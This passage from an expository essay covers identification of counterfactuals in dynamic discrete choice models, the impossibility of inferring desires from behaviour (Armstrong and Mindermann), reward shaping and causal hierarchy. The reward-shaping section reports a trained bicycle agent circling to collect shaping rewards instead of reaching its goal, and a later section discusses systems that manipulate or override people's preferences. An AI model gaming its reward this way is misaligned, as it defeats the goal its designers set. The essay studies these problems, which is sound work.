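In John Rust's 1987 model, a bus company repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace an engine. Old engines cost more to run, and a replacement sets the mileage back to zero, so each decision changes the problem the company faces next. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which what-if questions researchers can answer with such models.

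In each period, the agent is in a state that the researcher can observe, such as the engine's mileage. She chooses an action a and receives a payoff πₐ, which depends on the state, plus a random amount that only she observes. The action also determines the probabilities Fₐ of moving to each state in the next period. She maximises the expected sum of present and future payoffs, discounting future payoffs by a factor β for each period of delay.

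Let V be the total she can expect from a state before she sees the random amounts, and let vₐ be the total she can expect from choosing a now and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out the current random amount. Then:

vₐ = πₐ + βFₐV

V = vₐ + ψₐ

Here, V, vₐ, πₐ and ψₐ are lists with one entry for each state, and FₐV is the expected value of V in the next period. The term ψₐ depends only on how often she makes each choice. In the most common version of the model, it is a constant minus the logarithm of the probability that she chooses a. Combining the two equations gives

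πₐ = (I − βFₐ)V − ψₐ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

The researcher estimates Fₐ and the choice probabilities from data, and assumes a value for β and a distribution for the random amounts, but these do not determine V. The researcher can choose any value of V for each state, and the last equation will produce payoffs that fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. With two actions and six states, for example, there are twelve unknown payoffs but only six independent choice probabilities. Rust showed in 1994 that such models are not identified, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002.

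We can also express the missing information as the payoffs of a single reference action j. The last equation holds for j too, so V = (I − βFⱼ)⁻¹(πⱼ + ψⱼ). Putting this into the equation for πₐ gives

πₐ = Aₐπⱼ + bₐ

with Aₐ = (I − βFₐ)(I − βFⱼ)⁻¹ and bₐ = Aₐψⱼ − ψₐ. The researcher can calculate Aₐ and bₐ from the data, so anyone who knew the payoffs of action j in every state would know all the others.

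Researchers often set πⱼ to zero and call this a normalisation. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that data can't refute this choice without further restrictions, but that it may still change the model's counterfactual predictions. In the example of the three holidays, the choice of zero point was harmless because it shifted the utility of every outcome by the same constant. Setting πⱼ to zero instead fixes a separate zero point in each state, and the agent's choices affect which state she will be in.

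### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, and leaving brings in a scrap value of 10 from selling equipment. A firm that stays in earns a profit that depends on whether demand is high, medium or low, and pays a fixed cost of 5.5. A firm that stays out gets nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

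Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki showed in 2014 that, in models of entry and exit, a researcher who knows a firm's choice probabilities and its profits before fixed costs still can't work out its fixed cost, entry cost and scrap value separately. Researchers usually assume that the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero and estimate the rest.

| | True value | Estimate if scrap value is set to 0 | Estimate if fixed cost is set to 0 |
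|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |

All three columns imply the same behaviour. The third column follows from the first if the firm receives an extra 110 in every period that it begins in the market and pays 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 in every period that it is active. An active firm begins the next period in the market, so the payment cancels the discounted value of the next 110. A firm that starts out in the market also gains an initial 110, but it receives this whatever it does, so its choices stay the same. The scrap value becomes 10 + 110 = 120 and the entry cost 9 + 104.5 = 113.5. A firm that stays in the market gains 110 − 104.5 = 5.5, which cancels the fixed cost. The second column comes from the same calculation with −10 in place of 110.

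Suppose the government wants to encourage entry. It could pay each entrant either 0.9 or 10 per cent of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so the two policies are identical.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9, all three versions | 10% subsidy, true values | 10% subsidy, scrap value set to 0 | 10% subsidy, fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm outside enters when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
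| Chance that a firm inside stays when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |

The normalisation does not affect the prediction for the fixed payment, but it greatly affects the prediction for the percentage subsidy. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so reducing it by 10 per cent takes 0.05 away from entrants, and the model predicts that the subsidy will slightly discourage entry. If the researcher sets the fixed cost to zero, 10 per cent of the entry cost is 11.35, and the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. A reliable invoice for the true cost of entry would settle the question by showing how much the percentage is worth.

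In another of their experiments, the firm faces the lower entry cost of a second market, which is 6 instead of 9. The researcher doesn't know either figure and estimates both under the same normalisation. The change saves an entrant 3, but the estimated saving is 1.1 with the scrap value set to zero and 50.5 with the fixed cost set to zero. The chance of entry when demand is low should rise to 91.4 per cent, but the two estimated models put it at 81.7 and 100 per cent respectively.

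### A condition for having one answer

We can find out which changes behave like the fixed payment by following πⱼ through the algebra. Suppose a policy changes each action's payoffs from πₐ to Hₐπₐ + gₐ. The matrix Hₐ rescales or rearranges the old payoffs, and gₐ adds amounts that the researcher knows in advance. In the changed world, the payoffs and choices must again satisfy an equation of the earlier form:

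Hₐπₐ + gₐ = A′ₐ(Hⱼπⱼ + gⱼ) + b′ₐ

Here, A′ₐ comes from the new transition probabilities and b′ₐ from the new choice probabilities, which we want to predict. Replacing πₐ with Aₐπⱼ + bₐ and rearranging gives

b′ₐ = (HₐAₐ − A′ₐHⱼ)πⱼ + Hₐbₐ + gₐ − A′ₐgⱼ

The researcher knows everything on the right except πⱼ. If HₐAₐ = A′ₐHⱼ for every action a, πⱼ drops out, so all the hypotheses that fit the data predict the same new choices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary, and give a more general version for policies that mix the payoffs of different actions. For a fixed payment, Hₐ and Hⱼ are both the identity matrix and the transition probabilities stay the same, so both sides of the condition equal Aₐ.

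| What changes | Do all the hypotheses that fit agree about behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Payoffs rise or fall by amounts known in advance | Yes |
| All payoffs grow or shrink by the same factor | Yes |
| Payoffs of different actions in the same state change by different factors | No |
| One group of agents acquires another group's payoffs for one action | No |
| One group acquires another group's payoffs for all actions | Only if Aₐ is the same for both groups |
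| An action disappears and nothing else changes | Yes |
| A new action appears | Only if its payoffs and transition probabilities combine those of existing actions in a matching way |
| Transition probabilities change | Only if Aₐ stays the same, which is unusual |

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki had already reached the same conclusions about known payments and changed transition probabilities in 2014, as had Andriy Norets and Xun Tang. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that only three kinds of change to payoffs give a single answer for every possible set of transition probabilities: adding known payments, multiplying all payoffs by a common factor, and adding a constant to every payoff in every state. For any other change, a researcher has to check the condition against the data.

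In Rust's example, we can predict how often the company will replace engines if the price of a new engine rises by $500. But suppose higher wages for mechanics raise the cost of a replacement by 10 per cent. If that cost may vary with mileage in an unknown way, the prediction depends on how the researcher filled in the missing payoffs. Rust did so by assuming that a replacement costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run.

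In the entry example, the extra 110 makes the version with no fixed cost and the true version predict different behaviour when transition probabilities change. Suppose active firms now have a 20 per cent chance of losing their licence and starting the next period outside the market. The next 110 is then worth only 0.8 × 104.5 = 83.6 in advance, which no longer covers the charge of 104.5. Being active is therefore less attractive by 20.9 in the version with no fixed cost than in the true version.

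A change in the pattern of demand doesn't affect this balance, because the 110 doesn't depend on demand. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues make all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, all three versions predict that a firm outside the market will enter with a probability of 87 per cent. The predictions match because the researcher knows how profits vary with demand and correctly assumes that the scrap value, entry cost and fixed cost do not vary with it. The conclusion in the table applies to models without such assumptions. Many applied studies make these assumptions, and if they are correct, most of the studies' predictions about changes in the market do not depend on the normalisation.

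Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour may still predict different gains for the agent. If all payoffs double, they all predict the same action by the firm, but not the same gain. If the payments are known, they predict the same gain too.

### Cropland and fertiliser

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also apply the condition to American farmland, with data from several hundred counties between 2008 and 2013. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or uses it for something else, such as hay, pasture or fallow. Owners seldom switch. A field with crops has about an 85 per cent chance of having crops again the next year, while a field that has gone two years without them has a 1.6 per cent chance.

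The researchers estimate the model in two ways. The first follows a 2013 study by one of them, Paul Scott, and sets the cost of switching to or staying with "no crops" to zero. The second uses farmland sale prices. If the price of a field measures its expected total value to the owner, it supplies the missing V, and the researchers can calculate the payoffs instead of assuming some of them. If this method's own assumptions about the land market also hold, the researchers can reject the zero costs assumed in the first method.

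| Average cost of planting crops, per acre | With zeros assumed | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| After a year with crops | $722 | $1,229 |
| After one year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| After two or more years without crops | $5,071 | $4,530 |

The margins of error are wide, but the second set of estimates makes more sense. Resting a field for a year lets the soil recover, so it should not more than triple the cost of planting.

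One question is how much cropland there would be in the long run if crop returns rose by 10 per cent. The model identifies how strongly owners respond to returns, and the researchers observe the returns, so the change can be treated as a known payment. Both methods give an elasticity of 0.57, so cropland grows by about 0.57 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in returns.

The other question is how a tax on fertiliser would change the amount of cropland. A rested field needs less fertiliser, so the researchers represent the tax by raising the cost of planting crops two years in a row by a tenth of what a year's rest saves. According to the land-price estimates, a rest saves $1,229 − $1,119 = $110 on average, so the cost of replanting rises by $11. With the zeros assumed, a rest appears to *add* $1,862 to the cost, so the tax becomes a subsidy of $186. (The formula printed in the paper has the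 opposite sign, but only this reading fits the results and the explanation.) The model with the zeros predicts a 32 per cent increase in cropland, while the model with land prices predicts a decrease, apparently of 16 per cent.

### When the hypotheses disagree

If the hypotheses that fit the data give different answers, a researcher can report the whole range. Suppose that, in the entry example, she assumes only that the scrap value, entry cost and fixed cost are not negative. The entry cost could then be anything from 0 to 113.5, so a 10 per cent subsidy could be worth from 0 to 11.35. When demand is low, a firm outside the market would enter with a probability between 73.0 and 99.8 per cent. If the firm's accounts showed that its fixed cost was at least 5, the entry cost could not exceed 18.5, and the subsidy would be worth at most 1.85.

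In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in general, adding mild assumptions step by step to narrow the range. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (2020), applied it to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturers. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) calculate sets of predictions for competing firms, where even a single hypothesis may allow several outcomes. Bellot and colleagues, whose bounds appear in the previous section, have a similar purpose, but they treat the agent's utility as known and let its beliefs about unfamiliar situations vary.

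So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows the discount factor, β, but the choice data don't determine that either. A firm that cared nothing about the future would ignore the chance of cheaper re-entry, so a subsidy of 0.9 would leave its chance of staying in the market at 80.9 per cent when demand is medium. The prediction of 69.6 per cent depends on β being 0.95. Abbring and Daljord study a common way of estimating β, which uses events that affect an agent's future payoffs but not her present ones, such as the announcement of a regulation that will raise costs later. They show that such an event generally narrows β to a few values rather than one.

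Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) show in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that assumptions from economic theory can sometimes identify both the discount factor β and the payoffs without normalising the payoff of any action. One such assumption is that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. Applied to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who plant corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, this assumption puts β between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

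### If the agents' beliefs are wrong

Dynamic discrete choice models usually assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, so researchers estimate the transition probabilities Fₐ from what actually happened and treat them as what she expected. If they knew her expectations, perhaps from surveys of the kind Manski recommends, they could replace Fₐ with her probabilities without changing the rest of the algebra. If they don't know her expectations, her beliefs are another part of the hypothesis that they can vary while still fitting the data.

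In the question about demand, the prediction that 87 per cent of firms will enter assumes that they know about the new pattern. A firm that still expected the old pattern would keep entering 73 per cent of the time when demand was low.

Wrong beliefs can even affect the prediction for a fixed payment. With a subsidy of 0.9, firms in the market become less likely to stay when demand is medium, because it will be cheaper to come back later. But if they mistakenly believed that they could sit out a period and return without paying the entry cost again, they would never expect to collect the subsidy, and their chance of staying would remain at 80.9 per cent instead of falling to 69.6. With suitable payoffs, the hypothesis that firms hold this mistaken belief fits their past choices exactly as well as the hypothesis that their beliefs are correct, because for any beliefs about the transition probabilities,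 the equation for πₐ gives payoffs that reproduce those choices.

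## Hypotheses that agree under every change of circumstances

New offers, forecasts and a job at the swimming pool have separated H2, H3 and H4 from H1, but none of them has separated H5 from H1. If the woman of H5 enjoys losing a coin as much as she would mind it under H1, then with the rental firm's offer her expected gain is 0.2 from renting, 0.5 from carrying her umbrella and 0.8 from leaving it at home. She always picks the option she expects to enjoy least, so she rents, as under H1. The office's 0.4 coins would reduce her gain from leaving the umbrella at home to 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from carrying it, so she would leave it at home, again as under H1. A little algebra shows why no further test would separate H5 from H1.

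### Any desire fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent's environment as a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy π specifies an action for every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p turns any reward function into a policy. They represent an agent as a planner–reward pair (p, R), which is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The onlooker already knows the agent's whole policy, so he would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

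According to their Theorem 1, for every policy π and reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. The woman with the umbrella may want above all to be struck by lightning, if she plans in a way that makes her carry an umbrella regardless. The second part of the theorem, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce it.

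This is a no-free-lunch theorem, one of a family of results showing that no method can succeed in general without assumptions about the problem. It limits what anyone trying to help the agent can guarantee. The regret of a course of action is the difference between the most reward she could have had and the reward it brings her. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, his regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose he must choose between two options for her, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. If he picks one, his regret may be 2, the maximum. If he tosses a coin, his expected regret is 1 whichever option is better, and he can't guarantee anything lower.

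### Degenerate pairs and reversed pairs

For any policy π, it is easy to construct three compatible pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The first combines the planner from the proof, which they call indifferent, with a reward of zero for everything. This is a version of H4, in which the woman carries the umbrella and nothing matters to her. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else. She carries the umbrella because carrying it is the only thing she wants. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function −R_π. Here she carries the umbrella because carrying it is the only thing she dislikes and she always does what she dislikes most.

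The anti-greedy pair comes from the greedy one by reversing both the planner and the reward function, and we can do the same to any pair. The negative of a planner does with each reward function what the original planner would do with the opposite one, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Reversing H1 in this way gives H5. The reversal works for imperfect planners too. If she is a noisy chooser, reversing her planner puts a minus sign in front of each expected utility, and reversing her desires adds another. The signs cancel, so she carries the umbrella on 57 per cent of mornings under both hypotheses.

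Let E stand for her circumstances, meaning her options, her evidence and how her actions lead to results, and let p(R, E) be what she does in them. The identity (−p)(−R, E) = p(R, E) then holds for every E, as long as we reverse her utility for every outcome, including those she has never encountered.

The other degenerate pairs have no such guarantee, because we have to decide how they apply to situations that the original policy did not cover. A policy for the old mornings does not include renting. We could extend H4 by supposing that she reaches for the hall stand whatever else is on offer, in which case she turns down the rental and H4's prediction differs from H1's. Or we could let π cover every possible situation, so that it includes renting when the firm makes its offer. The indifferent planner would then match H1 everywhere, but to write out such a policy we would first have to know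 what she would do in each situation, perhaps by working it out from H1. The greedy pair's predictions also depend on how we extend it. After a forecast of 40 per cent, she still carries the umbrella if R_π rewards carrying it as such, but leaves it at home if R_π rewards whatever H1 would lead her to do.

H1 and H5 do give different answers if we ask what she would do if she made no mistakes, because this question changes her planner but keeps her desires the same. Under H1 she already makes no mistakes, so she would still carry the umbrella. Under H5 she would leave it at home and get soaked, because she would gain 0.8 instead of 0.5.

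We could also keep her planner the same and change her desires. If she came to love getting wet, H1 predicts that she would leave her umbrella at home, and H5 predicts that she would carry it. We could test this with a drug only if we already knew what the drug did to her desires. If she took one that was supposed to make people love getting wet and then left her umbrella at home, a defender of H5 would conclude that it had made her hate getting wet.

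### What more experiments can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not determine a reward function. With experimental unidentifiability, two reward functions both make the observed behaviour optimal but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. With representational unidentifiability, the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh prove that such reward functions can differ only in their zero point and unit.

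They also show that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a few experiments to recover the agent's reward function, up to its units. He can place each state on a scale from her least favourite to her favourite by offering her a choice between that state and a gamble on those two, as the lottery over holidays did for Bangkok. If he picks the odds well, each choice halves the range in which the state's reward can lie, so ten choices narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width. But no experiment can rule out that she is indifferent to everything, since an indifferent agent could make the same choices as one with definite desires.

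This scheme excludes H5 because Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. Reversing her utilities multiplies them by −1, and only multiplying by a positive number leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. An onlooker who doesn't know whether she is rational can't use that fact to rule out H5. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability, which arises when agents make mistakes and may remain even after observing them in more environments.

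### Reward shaping

Even for a perfectly rational agent, more changes are invisible if rewards can depend on where she came from as well as where she arrives. Programmers discovered this through reward shaping, which gives a learning system extra rewards to guide it. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use a bicycle to show how extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. The bicycle loses 1 for every step and gains 100 at its goal. If we add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better to go round in circles than to arrive. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a bicycle they had trained with rewards like these circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

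The slides present a solution from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward to each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of moves, the potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel after discounting, which leaves only −Φ of the starting state. The agent can't affect that amount, so the same policies remain optimal. The bicycle now loses an extra 3 for every step back, and circling no longer pays. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other added reward may change the optimal policy, unless we assume more about the environment. (Porteus had published a related result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.)

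In the market example, the version with no fixed cost differs from the true version by a payment of almost exactly this form, with a potential of −110 inside the market and zero outside. The payment departs from this form only because a firm pays the charge for being active even if it then loses its licence, which is why the two versions disagreed about that change. If firms paid only when they kept their licences, the versions would agree under any transition probabilities, but not if the discount factor changed.

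### One hypothesis or two?

If H1 and H5 agree about everything the woman would do, they may be the same hypothesis written in two notations. The table that introduced the umbrella hypotheses made the same double reversal by listing H1's costs instead of its utilities, and that gives no reason to think she is perverse.

Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, describes constructivists as holding that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities are only a way of representing them. For a constructivist, any two representations of the same preferences are equivalent, so even H3 would be H1 in another notation for her present choices between acts.

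Elliott rejects this view and takes credences and utilities to be real psychological quantities that help cause preferences. But very different numbers can represent the same quantities. We usually measure length with numbers that add when two rods are laid end to end. If we instead used 10 to the power of the length in metres, the numbers would multiply. We would have to rewrite some laws of physics to match, but the rods would be no different. Similarly, we could replace each credence p with 10 to the power of p and rewrite the formula for expected utility as a product.

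Roughly, Elliott counts two theories as describing the same psychology if one fixed rule translates each credence, and another each utility, one number at a time. The translation must preserve the agent's preferences and still allow any credences to be combined with any utilities. By this test, H1 and H3 describe different psychologies, even though they predict the same choices from every menu of acts. Carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 0.5 in all weathers under H1, but 2 or 0.125 depending on the weather under H3, and no fixed rule can turn 0.5 into both. Elliott does not discuss reversing the sign of utilities, but H5 seems to pass the test. It changes each utility x to −x and keeps the credences the same, and an agent who prefers lower expected utility then has the same preferences as before.

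Whether H5 is only a change of notation depends on what its words mean. If "enjoys" in H5 means what "minds" means in H1, the two hypotheses are the same. But then we must also translate "if she made no mistakes", and the answer under H5 becomes that she would carry the umbrella. If "enjoys" has its ordinary meaning, H5 and H1 are incompatible descriptions of her, and anyone who defends H5 has to explain what could make it true.

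### Mistakes and welfare

The claim would matter to a friend who was thinking of hiding her umbrella for her own good. The rows below use different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

| Hypothesis | What she loses each morning by her own choice | What hiding the umbrella does for her |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| H5 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward for carrying | 0 | −1 |
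| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for carrying | 1 | +1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to manipulation. Suppose an advertisement leads someone to buy something she would not otherwise have bought. One explanation is that she is rational throughout, and the advertisement gave her a new desire that the purchase satisfies. Another is that her desires never changed, and the advertisement made her act against them. Both explanations fit what she does with and without the advertisement, but the advertiser has overridden her preferences only if the second is true.

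They propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. They admit that this definition has no natural zero point. A system would count as overriding her preferences if it merely failed to make her perfectly rational, while one that took control away from her might not.

### Looking inside the agent

Examining how the agent works might show which hypothesis is true. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice's poker game and give two short programs, either of which could make her call. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader would naturally conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

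That conclusion relies on the names of the variables in the program, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Commenting on an Alignment Forum post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Besides, the two Alices would behave differently if they knew Bob's hand, so they are easier to tell apart than H1 and H5.

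In reward shaping, learners with different mechanisms can behave identically. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. If those initial estimates come from the same potential as the shaping rewards, both learners revise their estimates in the same way throughout. Their behaviour is then indistinguishable for a broad class of rules for choosing actions, though a programmer could still tell them apart by reading the code.

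So there can be facts about mechanisms that we could never learn from behaviour. It is harder to establish whether they are facts about desires. Suppose a scan of the umbrella carrier's brain showed a signal for each option, and she always took the option with the weakest signal. We could interpret the signal as desire, in which case she perversely chooses what she wants least, or as aversion, in which case her choices are sensible. To decide, we would need to connect the signal to something else, such as feelings of pleasure, and we would need a way of recognising pleasure that did not already assume one of these interpretations.

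### Do we need normative assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an onlooker must make assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply these assumptions. They argue that a preference for simple hypotheses is not enough. They call the required assumptions normative and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

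H5 also fits evidence besides the woman's choices, such as her statement that she hates getting wet, because she may want to tell the truth and, perversely, lie. Evolution doesn't give us a reason to prefer H1 either, even though the woman of H5 always thwarts her own desires, because natural selection depends on what creatures do, and both women do exactly the same things.

Another hope is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a program to learn how a demonstrator plans. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong planner. But the program needed an approximate, trainable form of planning, and the approximation worsened the estimates much more than learning the planner improved them. They recommend a middle way between learning everything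 and building in known human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in methods that start with a noisily rational planner and adapt it to the data, but that starting point is an assumption that favours H1 over H5.

A person's mistakes can make her preferences easier to infer if the observer knows what kind of mistakes she makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer cannot tell from her behaviour which she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can tell which she prefers. An observer who did not know that she was an optimist could not infer this as safely.

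A more philosophical objection is that the meaning of "desire" is enough to dismiss H5, without any norms. If wanting something partly consists in tending to pursue it, nobody could always pursue the opposite of what she wants. This seems a good reason to reject a complete reversal, but we cannot use it to identify which of a person's ordinary choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us would call that a bias, but would not call it a bias to pay more for chocolate that tastes better. Both are regular patterns in what people pay, and the meaning of "desire" alone does not explain why only one is an error.

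We also cannot always rely on people to judge whether their own choices are rational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

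## Why a predictor can ignore the ambiguity, and where it no longer can

The neighbour who keeps a tally of the woman's mornings has no view on whether H1 or H5 is true, but he predicts her behaviour as well as someone who does. The same seems to apply to a machine that learns to predict people from records of what they have done.

1. We score a predictor on the probabilities it gives to the behaviour that then occurs.
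2. Observationally equivalent hypotheses give that behaviour the same probabilities.
3. So equivalent hypotheses earn the same score on any record from the same source, and no score favours one of them.
4. A predictor that gives those probabilities without representing any hypothesis earns the same score too.

Predictors are commonly scored by negative log-likelihood. If a predictor gave probability p to what happened, its loss is −ln p, which is zero if it was certain and right, and very large if it was confident and wrong. Suppose the woman is the noisy chooser who carries her umbrella on 57 per cent of mornings. A predictor that always gives 57 per cent has an average loss of 0.682, and no other fixed figure does better. Always giving 50 per cent, for example, has a loss of 0.693. H1, H2, H3 and H5 all lead to 57 per cent, and so does the tally once it is long enough.

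### What the records contain

A predictor has to learn before it can score well, and a hypothesis can help it learn. If the woman's mornings vary in the colour of the sky, the forecast and the rental fee, a neighbour who only counts what she does needs a separate tally for every combination, whereas one who assumes H1 can predict what she will do in combinations he has never seen. This is a reason to use some hypothesis about her, but H5 would help him as much as H1.

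The second premise is true by definition, but how much it implies depends on which hypotheses are equivalent. If the record includes mornings with the rental offer, H2 and H4 no longer fit. If it includes forecasts whose figures she adopts, H3 doesn't fit either. The records machines learn about people from contain many forecasts, price changes, new jobs and broken umbrellas, so they leave far fewer rival hypotheses than a dataset of identical mornings.

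They also contain people's stated reasons, and what someone writes after saying that she hates getting wet may depend on whether H1 or H2 is true of her. People also write about one another's motives and mistakes, and to predict such writing, a predictor has to learn which choices people tend to call irrational, along with the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think we need. But it can learn to predict these judgements without treating them as correct, and accepting them would not improve its score.

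### Hypotheses that are almost equivalent

A finite record may also fail to separate hypotheses that are not equivalent. Suppose the noisy chooser hears and accepts a forecast of 40 per cent on one morning in a thousand. On those mornings, she would carry the umbrella 48 per cent of the time under H1 and 75 per cent under H2. If H1 is true, a predictor that relies on H2 loses an extra 0.17 on each of these mornings, but only 0.00017 per morning when averaged over all mornings.

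An onlooker would need about 17 such mornings, on average, before her record became twenty times as probable under H1 as under H2. If one morning in a thousand is like this, that would take 47 years. A million similar people would supply a thousand such mornings every day, so a larger record can solve this problem. But whoever trains the predictor may stop once its average score is nearly as good as possible, when the predictor may still be badly wrong about rare situations. A larger record from the same source also doesn't help with situations that never occur in that source.

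### Looking at a forecast and being shown one

Even a common situation can mislead. Imagine a town of 100 people, half cautious and half carefree, on a day when the forecast is dry. The cautious people are more likely to look at the forecast.

| | Number | Look at the forecast | Carry an umbrella if they haven't seen it | Carry an umbrella if they have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 40 | 90% | 70% |
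| Carefree | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10% |

The forecast makes both cautious and carefree people less likely to carry an umbrella. But of the 50 people who looked at it, 29 (58 per cent) carry umbrellas, 28 of them cautious and one carefree. Of the 50 who didn't look, 17 (34 per cent) carry them, nine cautious and eight carefree.

Suppose we record only whether each passer-by looked at the forecast and whether he had an umbrella. Another hypothesis that fits this record equally well is that the townspeople are all alike, some of them happen to look at the forecast, and any thought of the weather reminds them to take an umbrella. Both hypotheses correctly predict that the next passer-by who has looked at the forecast has a 58 per cent probability of having an umbrella.

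The council now puts the forecast on a screen that nobody can miss. If the townspeople differ in temperament, 70 per cent of the cautious and 10 per cent of the carefree will carry umbrellas, or 40 per cent of the town. If they are all alike and only need reminding, 58 per cent will. The present figure is 46 per cent, so the screen will lower it under the first hypothesis and raise it under the second. A predictor that represents neither hypothesis can only predict 58 per cent, the rate it learned from people who chose to look.

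The difference arises because a person's choice to look at the forecast is evidence about what she is like, while the council's decision to show it to her is not. It would help to have a record that followed the same people for weeks, which would show who is cautious, or an experiment that used a coin toss to decide who saw the forecast. Where the records contain such experiments, questions about the effects of showing people information can be in distribution.

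The mistake can be harmful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which doctors tend to give a drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. About 74 per cent of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. If everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

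### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions into three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how common something is among cases that arise without intervention, doing covers interventions, and imagining covers questions like the one about last Tuesday's tea.

Let L₁(M), L₂(M) and L₃(M) be all the answers that a structural causal model M gives in each layer. Doing *collapses* to seeing for the true model M* if, for every model M,

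L₁(M) = L₁(M*) implies L₂(M) = L₂(M*)

This has the same form as the test that Skalse and colleagues use to decide whether data about rewards are sufficient. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, stated formally in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the models for which a higher layer collapses to a lower one have measure zero. Roughly, if the true model were picked at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting such a model would be zero. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) show that, without further assumptions, the intervention layer never collapses to the observation layer, although the counterfactual layer can collapse to the intervention layer in special cases.

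The theorem implies that even a perfect predictor of the town's passers-by, trained on an unlimited record, would lack the answers to some questions about doing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much can be missing. In one family of models, a description of fixed length can answer every question about seeing, but the length needed for questions about doing grows with the square of the model's size.

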